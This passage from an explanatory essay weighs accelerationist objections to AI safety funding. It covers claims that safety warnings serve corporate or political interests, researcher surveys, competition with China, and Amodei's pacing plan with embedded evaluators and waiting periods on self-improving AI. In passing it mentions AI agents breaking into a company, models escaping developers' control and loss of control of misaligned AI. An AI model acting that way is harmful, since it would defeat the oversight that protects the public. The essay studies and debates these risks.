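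For the first project, *a* might be 90%, because customers want accurate answers and TruthfulQA scores rise with capability. The grant would then be worth $3 million, less than it costs. Few customers ask for a model that knows less, and the results on WMDP suggest that the bioweapons problem gets worse as models improve. A company can filter a model it runs itself, but people who download a model can remove the filters. If *a* is 30% for the second project, that grant is worth $21 million.

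Applicants should not supply these estimates alone, since they want the money. A comment on *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* warns that companies could claim alignment subsidies for capabilities work under another name. To prevent this, a donor can ask an outsider to estimate *a*. The donor can also require each team to test its method on a fixed model and report both safety and general ability before and after. For the bioweapons project, the outsider should also try to restore the missing knowledge with a little extra training. If that takes an afternoon, *B* is close to zero and the donor should not fund the project.

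## Is AI safety a cover for corporate or political interests?

A donor who distrusts applicants' estimates of their own projects may also distrust their claims about the danger of AI. Many accelerationists think alarm about AI serves the people who raise it, though they disagree about whether those people are company executives, wealthy donors or Democrats.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen makes the most careful version of the charge, using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1983 Yandle described how two groups supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could please both using only the Baptists' moral arguments.

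In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls sincere safety campaigners "Baptists." His "bootleggers" are executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI suppliers and shut out start-ups and open-source projects. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. He then blurs this distinction by suggesting that anyone paid a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

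Firms do exploit sincere campaigns. After Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1977, federal rules made new coal-fired power stations remove a fixed share of the sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Mines in the eastern United States, which sold high-sulphur coal, wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal, and the rule removed much of the reason to switch. The mines' lobbying led to a badly designed rule that cost more than necessary, but the smoke was still harmful.

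AI rules could go wrong in the same way, because complying with a rule can cost a small firm almost as much as a large one. A hypothetical licence fee of $20 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in sales, but 40% for a start-up with $50 million. The large company might welcome the fee if it drove the start-up out of business. A law can remove most of this advantage by exempting small developers, and California's SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest ones. The risk of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to examine how a law is written, but it doesn't justify refusing to fund safety research.

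According to Basu, Sacks targets a broader group, a well-funded network that he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and says includes former Biden officials. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, adds that Sacks includes organisations linked to effective altruism in this network and accuses them of seeking rules that would make the United States less competitive.

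Other critics call the warnings advertising. Alexander summarises their theory as the idea that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to do your office work. He also describes a theory that companies talk about extinction to distract people from plagiarism and water use.

Some of these accusations conflict. Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, while Andreessen thinks such regulations would make those companies richer. Rules could slow every company and hurt the small ones most, but anyone who makes both accusations needs to say which effect is larger.

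### September 2026

Employees of frontier companies had raised the subject before the dispute became national news in September. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included leading scientists at rival companies, such as John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

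On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. That week Sacks and his co-hosts on the All-In podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming election and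 the growth of open-source AI.

On the weekend of 12–13 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. Trump began his counter-attack on Monday 14 September with a series of posts that likened fear of AI to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He then phoned in to an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and told an audience of thousands that robots would not be taking over.

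Pentagon officials attacked effective altruism by name. A department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian".

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, to 2009. That year, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Some members later decided that protecting future generations from catastrophe mattered more, and many of them gave money to AI safety or went to work at AI companies.

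The officials' suspicion has some basis. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It disclosed at the time that its director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president. Scribner writes that Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither Amodei identifies as an effective altruist. The people who fund, build and evaluate these systems often know one another well, so outsiders have good reason to ask how independent the oversight is.

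The charge of partisanship is weaker. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites. But *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsers on both the right and the left. They include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute also endorsed it, so the declaration is hardly independent of the safety movement. Still, conservative Christian groups would be unlikely to support it if AI safety were a cover for left-wing politics.

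### Who was behind the backlash?

Johnston investigated the accusers in the newsletter Model Republic. He used AI tools to search Twitter for keywords and found the 10,000 posts and dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He then counted how often each of the nine lines of attack appeared every day. Besides the claim about liability law, they included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR. All of these were old arguments, but each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

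Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, or political groups that oppose AI regulation. Others had no known connection to the industry, and a few belonged to left-wing critics who think the industry invented the danger to promote itself.

Johnston is an interested party because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. He also chose the accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from insiders. The spike could mean coordination, but Coxon's posts had more than 173 million views by late September, and thousands of people reacting separately would also have produced a spike. Evidence of payments or shared instructions would settle the question. Johnston did not run the same analysis on safety advocates,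 though he concedes that many well-funded groups promote their side too.

His evidence does support the more modest claim that people with a stake in avoiding regulation wrote a lot of the posts, though that stake doesn't make them wrong about liability law.

### Do people with nothing to gain also worry?

Alexander argues that people outside AI companies worry about the danger just as much as people inside them, when they should worry much less if the companies had invented it to raise their share prices. His main evidence is the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation. He also points to people who gave up money or prestigious jobs to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

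Coxon's case is similar. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in it would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused both companies. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which a person trying to cause a sensation would probably have left out, though he feared the company would do so under pressure.

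Individual cases can be unrepresentative, however, since a researcher who isn't alarmed has no reason to resign and make headlines. Alexander also wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, so he is not a neutral observer. The survey is better evidence because its organisers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, whatever their opinions.

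AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the survey works, mainly using the 2023 round, which it describes as very similar to the 2024 round. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Many respondents received about $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction.

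Still, only 15% of those invited took part. Half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. If everyone who didn't take part thought the chance was lower, the share of all invited researchers giving 5% or more would be only 7.5%. AI Impacts makes the good reply that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no cause to promote, gave the same median of 5%. But this also means that some of the estimates had little thought behind them. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has argued for slowing AI down.

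In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) got very different results by asking an open question. They think asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as if they could see the future and hides their uncertainty.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | about 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Replies analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
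| Share of those invited | 15% | 4% |
| Question | How likely is human extinction or a similar disaster? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
| Result | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 3% named existential risk |

The two results are compatible. A homeowner may worry most about the mortgage and still think there is a 5% chance of a serious fire. In the second survey, malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. The surveys are evidence against both the claim that companies made up the danger and the claim that most researchers think about little else.

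They also help explain why 72% in Alexander's survey wanted safety research to have higher priority. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, reporting the 2023 round, found broad agreement that research "aimed at minimizing risks from AI systems" deserved more priority. That phrase covers fraud and misinformation as well as extinction. Many researchers evidently support such work while expecting AI to do far more good than harm.

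*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether learning about the subject makes people worry or whether worried people choose to study it.

### Sincere and self-interested

Alexander also shows that company leaders held these fears before they had anything to sell. Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who proposed that AI developers form a coalition to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

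Alexander concludes that all the stories about a corporate plot are clearly false. His evidence is strong against the idea that Amodei invented his fears to benefit Anthropic. It is weaker against Andreessen's theory, in which the campaigners are sincere and companies profit anyway, and the same person can be both a sincere campaigner and someone who profits.

Karpf criticises Amodei on roughly these grounds, though from the left. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But he points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He says every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, partly because the plan would make rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to be a real check on Anthropic,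 and that the company can revoke any authority METR has.

Karpf wants the government to take more control. He cites Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection and competition agency), who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable. His criticism therefore doesn't support the accelerationist case for leaving the industry alone. If Anthropic's leaders are sincere and still can't be trusted to put safety ahead of profit, the case for testers whom the companies don't pay is stronger.

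Whether a rule benefits Anthropic is also a poor test of its merit. A carmaker that already fits seat belts would benefit from a law that made its competitors fit them, and so would passengers. Legislators should ask whether the rule prevents harm at a reasonable cost, and whether a version that favoured Anthropic less would work just as well.

### Voters and campaign money

Most Americans were already worried about AI eleven months before September 2026, so a "psyop" that month can't have created that majority. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of it. Forlini reports a later Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that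 AI would destroy humanity. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show whether fear grew. They also don't show that the fear is justified, since most respondents have no special knowledge of AI.

Both camps spent heavily to influence the November midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI safety laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First Action has other donors, and neither figure includes money raised later in the campaign, so the true ratio of the two sides' funding may be quite different. The donations show that the industry was not united behind regulation. Anthropic's gift fits fairly well with Andreessen's theory that safety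 rules would make big AI companies richer, but his own firm and OpenAI's president were funding the campaign against those rules.

The political fund Leading the Future hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that helped defeat a few hostile candidates and frightened many others. *Failing the Future*, a spring 2026 essay by a writer who wants accelerationism to survive, argues that the plan was backfiring. The fund had singled out Alex Bores, a congressional candidate responsible for New York's fairly moderate AI safety law, and its attacks raised his profile and brought him donations. The essay predicted that people would dispute the fund's effect on the race whoever won, so the result would do little to frighten other politicians.

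Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results are therefore weak evidence that either side's money changed many votes or that voters chose candidates for their views on AI safety.

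### What a motive can prove

A motive affects how much a person's word is worth as evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. An independent researcher would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the researcher's warning should raise the 10% to

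(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%.

An executive who profits from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 85% of the time if it weren't. By the same formula, the warning raises the probability of danger from 10% to only about 10.5%. A strong enough motive can therefore make a warning almost worthless as evidence, but the warning would lower the probability only if the executive were more likely to warn about a false danger than a real one. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any others.

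Reassurance from people with a stake in AI deserves the same skepticism. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs one worth $3 billion. If they would play down the danger whether or not it existed, their confidence is very weak evidence that AI is safe. Their arguments still need an answer, just as Amodei's do, because an investor's stake doesn't make the claim that evolution gave AI no drives any stronger or weaker.

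The motive argument does justify some demands on both camps. Researchers, campaigners and commentators should disclose their funders, their employers and any shares they own. Safety groups should publish enough detail for critics to check their results, and so should groups that say existing law is enough. Critics can check much of the evidence about how models behave. The o3 experiment, for instance, would give the same results whoever paid for it, if done properly, and OpenAI could let a hostile team repeat it. A donor who worries that safety researchers exaggerate could fund that team.

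## Must safety slow AI down, and would China gain?

One argument against safety work can be made even if safety advocates are sincere and the danger is real. It is that testing and oversight take time and slow only the companies that do them, which are mostly American. If Chinese companies carry on at full speed, they will overtake the American ones, and a world led by the Chinese government would be less free and probably no safer. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, uses this argument against Amodei's call for slower development. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, thinks September's quarrel over slowing down was as much about competition with China as about AI itself.

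Most people in democracies would rather not live in a world led by Beijing. The dispute is mainly about three factual premises: that safety slows AI development, that the American lead is small enough to lose, and that China would not slow down if the United States did.

### Does safety cost speed?

Studying a finished model doesn't delay training the next one, though it uses staff and chips that could have gone to capabilities. Safety does slow a company down when it holds a model back. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had postponed pre-training its next model, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, until at least January. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no accident had prompted it, and that more than 100 technical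 staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. This suggests that investors didn't expect a six-week delay to do the company serious harm. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and the rise may partly reflect the plan Amodei published the same day for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

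Some safety work can even lengthen a country's lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a country can't stay far ahead if its rival can steal its models. The paper says that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only the highest level would keep out a determined and well-resourced government. Part of Anthropic's delay was to protect its models from theft. An accelerationist who worries about China should want more of that work, even if it causes a few weeks' delay.

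The premise that safety slows AI down is therefore true of delays but not of much safety research. It is a much stronger objection to a rule that holds back a model for three months than to a research grant.

### How large is the lead?

By late 2026 the American lead was a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable Chinese model, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months. According to Parekh, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

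Raschka used scores on general benchmarks, which developers can train for, while Epoch AI looked at a single skill. Both compared models the public can use, but the leading American companies have stronger ones they haven't released, so the true lead may be longer.

Accelerationists are right that the United States could lose its lead over China. A six-week delay amounts to about a quarter of a six-month lead and nearly half of a three-month one. But the lead would shrink by less than the delay if Chinese developers learn from American models. They can train their own systems on the answers of better models, a technique called distillation, and they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly.

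The consequences of losing the lead are less clear. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar doubt. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might be able to dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A country that fell a few months behind would then lose some sales and prestige but not its independence.

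An accelerationist can answer that self-improving AI would turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that both countries' AI doubles in capability every six months. A three-month lead then makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as capable as the other country's. If AI systems take over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. This is the best reason to fear a small Chinese lead, but it is also a reason to fear self-improvement itself. The leader would have to keep control of systems that were changing much faster than anyone could study them, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country can't dominate others with AI it doesn't control.

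### Would China slow down too?

The two governments were at least talking about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, that agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

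These contacts disprove the claim that China won't discuss the danger, though they don't show that it would accept limits. A hotline is useful once something has gone wrong, but neither government promised to restrict training or let the other inspect its data centres.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to severely restrict trade. The threat might get China to negotiate, but it might also persuade Beijing that talk of safety is a pretext for holding China back. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, thinks China has to become properly scared of AI. Safety research could help, because a convincing demonstration that models escape their developers' control should worry Beijing as much as Washington. Whether the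 third premise holds therefore depends partly on safety funding.

### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* gives the most systematic reply to the rivalry argument. In it, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant much of the case for a race, including that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let one country dominate the others, that it matters a great deal which country gets it, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. They then ask whether racing would serve a country's own interests.

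They present the argument as a game between two countries. Each number in the table is one country's payoff, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A lead may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

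In the first row, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The second row takes account of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list loss of control of a misaligned AI, misuse by the winner, a war started by a country that fears losing, a series of disruptions that society can't absorb, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Alignment research deals directly only with loss of control. The other dangers need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build. AI might also help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting and leave less time to negotiate in a crisis.

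Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs advanced models, so slowing AI down slows alignment too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers get half as long to study the models at each level before better ones replace them. A second answer is that safety tests lose most of their value if a country can't risk stopping when a model fails. The first answer is incomplete and easier to rebut than the second, because AI systems that do alignment research might make up some of the lost time.

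The third row reflects doubts about whether a small lead would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but it still never does worse than holding back. It ties if the rival holds back and wins if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the last row, where cooperation is worth more than winning alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

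*p* > 1/3.

The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are only rankings, but any numbers in the same order would produce some threshold. A country should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasise checking compliance and punishing cheats. Training the most capable models still takes large data centres, which are fairly easy to monitor, although more efficient methods may eventually make them unnecessary. Racing lowers *p* by convincing the rival that restraint is hopeless.

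Their case would be much stronger under two conditions they also mention: human extinction is worse than domination by a rival, and racing makes extinction likely enough. The payoff when both race would then fall below zero, so a country should hold back even if it is certain that its rival won't.

Some of their evidence is out of date. In 2025 they could argue that no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers moved freely between countries. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and Trump was citing the fear of coming second to China as a reason for caution about controls. These changes make their claim that no race had started much weaker, and make it more urgent to heed their point that a race can be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

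### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei once thought a slowdown pointless. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalled that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, as if psychologists had tried to study people by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, and he thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce such dangers. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen in order:

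1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, because some agreements of this kind raise legal problems.
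3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Meanwhile the United States keeps its controls on exports to China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. By the end of November it had embedded staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson. Evaluators inside a company can see much more than outsiders who test a finished model. In July, for example, they might have noticed that OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring software for the tests that went wrong. Embedded evaluators also make agreements between rivals easier to trust, because each company can learn from a third party whether the others are complying.

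In his November essay, Amodei proposes turning the plan into law. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only at release. The government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A company would have to stop if a model crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

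The newest element is a limit on AI improving itself. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any person understanding the result. He doesn't object to AI systems writing code and filtering data for their developers, as they already do. The law would impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its staff can still use the model for safety and security during that time, which gives safety researchers a short head start with the best tool available.

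Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers to block models that lack safeguards, because a company can then win permission to continue by making its technology safer.

Karpf objects that evaluators would lack the legal power of bank supervisors. The November proposal would largely solve that problem, but only if Congress passes it. Until then, evaluators can report alarming findings but can't stop anything.

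### Objections from both sides

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued for faster AI development without new regulation. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he told a conference in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). That week he also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, although a few weeks earlier he had said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He accepted that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argues that once AI starts building AI, speed and safety become the same strategy, because the leading country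 can protect itself best.

A better objection is that a law would bind American companies at once, while a deal with China might take years or never come. If a company produced two frontier models a year and waited the full 60 to 90 days for each, it would lose four to six months a year, enough to use up a six-month lead in 12 to 18 months. The true loss would be smaller, because the company could continue its research with older models and Chinese developers would have less to copy.

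Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Their argument is persuasive for a two-week wait, but much less so for repeated 90-day waits if the lead is only three months. Accelerationists could reasonably ask Congress to let the agency shorten the wait if the gap closed.

People who want a halt consider the same proposal absurdly weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's first plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each gives humanity 84 more days. He thinks a company on course to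 destroy the world should stop on its own, whatever its rivals do.

That principle is hard to dispute, but Amodei doesn't believe he is on such a course. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can build such systems safely. Stopping alone also has a practical drawback, since in Gan's model one company that slows down removes much less risk than three that slow down together. Häggström's side hopes that the shock of one company stopping would move governments and the public to restrain the rest. Nobody has tried it, so the size of that effect is a guess.

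The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to a different part of the plan, arguing that a danger to everyone needs an authority with wider support than one group of democracies has. It proposes a United Nations process for verifying what AI developers do. The UN would have a better claim to speak for countries that build no frontier models but would suffer from a catastrophe. The process would probably also be slow, and could achieve little without the consent of the United States and China.

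### Getting speed and safety together

Some people who want fast progress think speed and safety are compatible. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism (d/acc) in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that endanger them. The protective ones include vaccines, air filters that stop germs from spreading indoors, and software that is hard to hack. He prefers defences that don't put a government or company in charge of everyone else, so d/acc also responds to the libertarian fear of central control.

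Much of the rivalry argument also does not apply to defensive technology. Americans are less safe if China copies their missiles, but they benefit if it copies their air filters, because a pandemic that starts in China is then less likely to reach them. A country can share such inventions freely, and it loses little if its rival develops them first.

The weakness of d/acc is that many tools work for both attack and defence. Parekh says Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. A criminal with the same model could look for the same kinds of flaw in systems that nobody has repaired. Air filters and secure software also might not contain a misaligned AI far more capable than people. Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggested building chips that would let the world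 cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. In late 2026 he criticised Scott Alexander's case against one company stopping alone, and Häggström counts him as an ally in that debate. Buterin's version of accelerationism leaves room for a pause and gives its supporters many safety projects to fund.

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues for pacing as the quicker route: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The line adapts a military saying about people who rush, make mistakes and lose more time than they saved. Whether it is true of AI depends on three quantities. Let *d* be the number of years that pacing adds, *q* the amount by which it lowers the chance of an accident that halts development, and *H* the length of the halt in years. On average, pacing gets there sooner if

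*q* × *H* > *d*.

As an invented example, suppose that pacing delays AI by one year but cuts the chance of a ten-year halt from 20% to 5%. It then saves a year and a half on average, for a net gain of six months. If the halt would last only two years, pacing saves less than four months on average, which doesn't make up for the one-year delay. The argument therefore works only if the halt would be long. An accelerationist who finds a long halt plausible has a reason to support safety work even without caring about the accident's victims.

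### Would one disaster bring harsher limits?

Nuclear power is the usual example of how a single accident can set a technology back by decades. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Hardly anyone was harmed, but the accident turned many Americans against nuclear power, and regulators imposed costly new requirements. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan temporarily shut down all its reactors and Germany decided to close its own permanently. Accelerationists who regret the decline of nuclear power therefore have reason to fear an AI accident that frightens the public.

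The comparison has several weak points. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before 1979, because construction costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. France kept building after Three Mile Island and opened dozens of reactors in the 1980s, so an accident doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Governments that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead, but a government that gave up advanced AI would have no obvious substitute and would fear falling behind its rivals. Air travel has also grown enormously over decades in which investigators studied crashes and regulators tightened the rules.

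In the break-ins of summer 2026, AI agents attacked a real company. Newspapers covered the story around the world, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. This suggests that governments won't halt AI development over a minor accident, so a supporter of Rao's argument can't assume a large *H*. But nobody was hurt, so the break-ins are little evidence of what would follow a disaster with thousands of deaths.

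Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a political version of the argument. He says that accelerationists who defeat even moderate rules may face much harsher ones when public opinion turns against them. The November midterms give him some support. Johnson describes the elections as defined partly by a backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had said in September that regulating AI would be a priority for a Democratic majority. Transformer wrote that strong legislation had become much more likely, although AI had probably not decided many races. But many voters were angry about electricity bills and jobs, which alignment research does nothing to improve. Leicht's argument therefore gives accelerationists a better reason to accept moderate rules than to fund safety research.

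## How much is spent on AI safety, and would more be worth it?

The value of another research grant depends partly on what others already fund. Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety spending. Many of the large figures in circulation cover every charitable cause, add up several years, or count shares in AI companies that their owners have only promised to give away.

### What donors give

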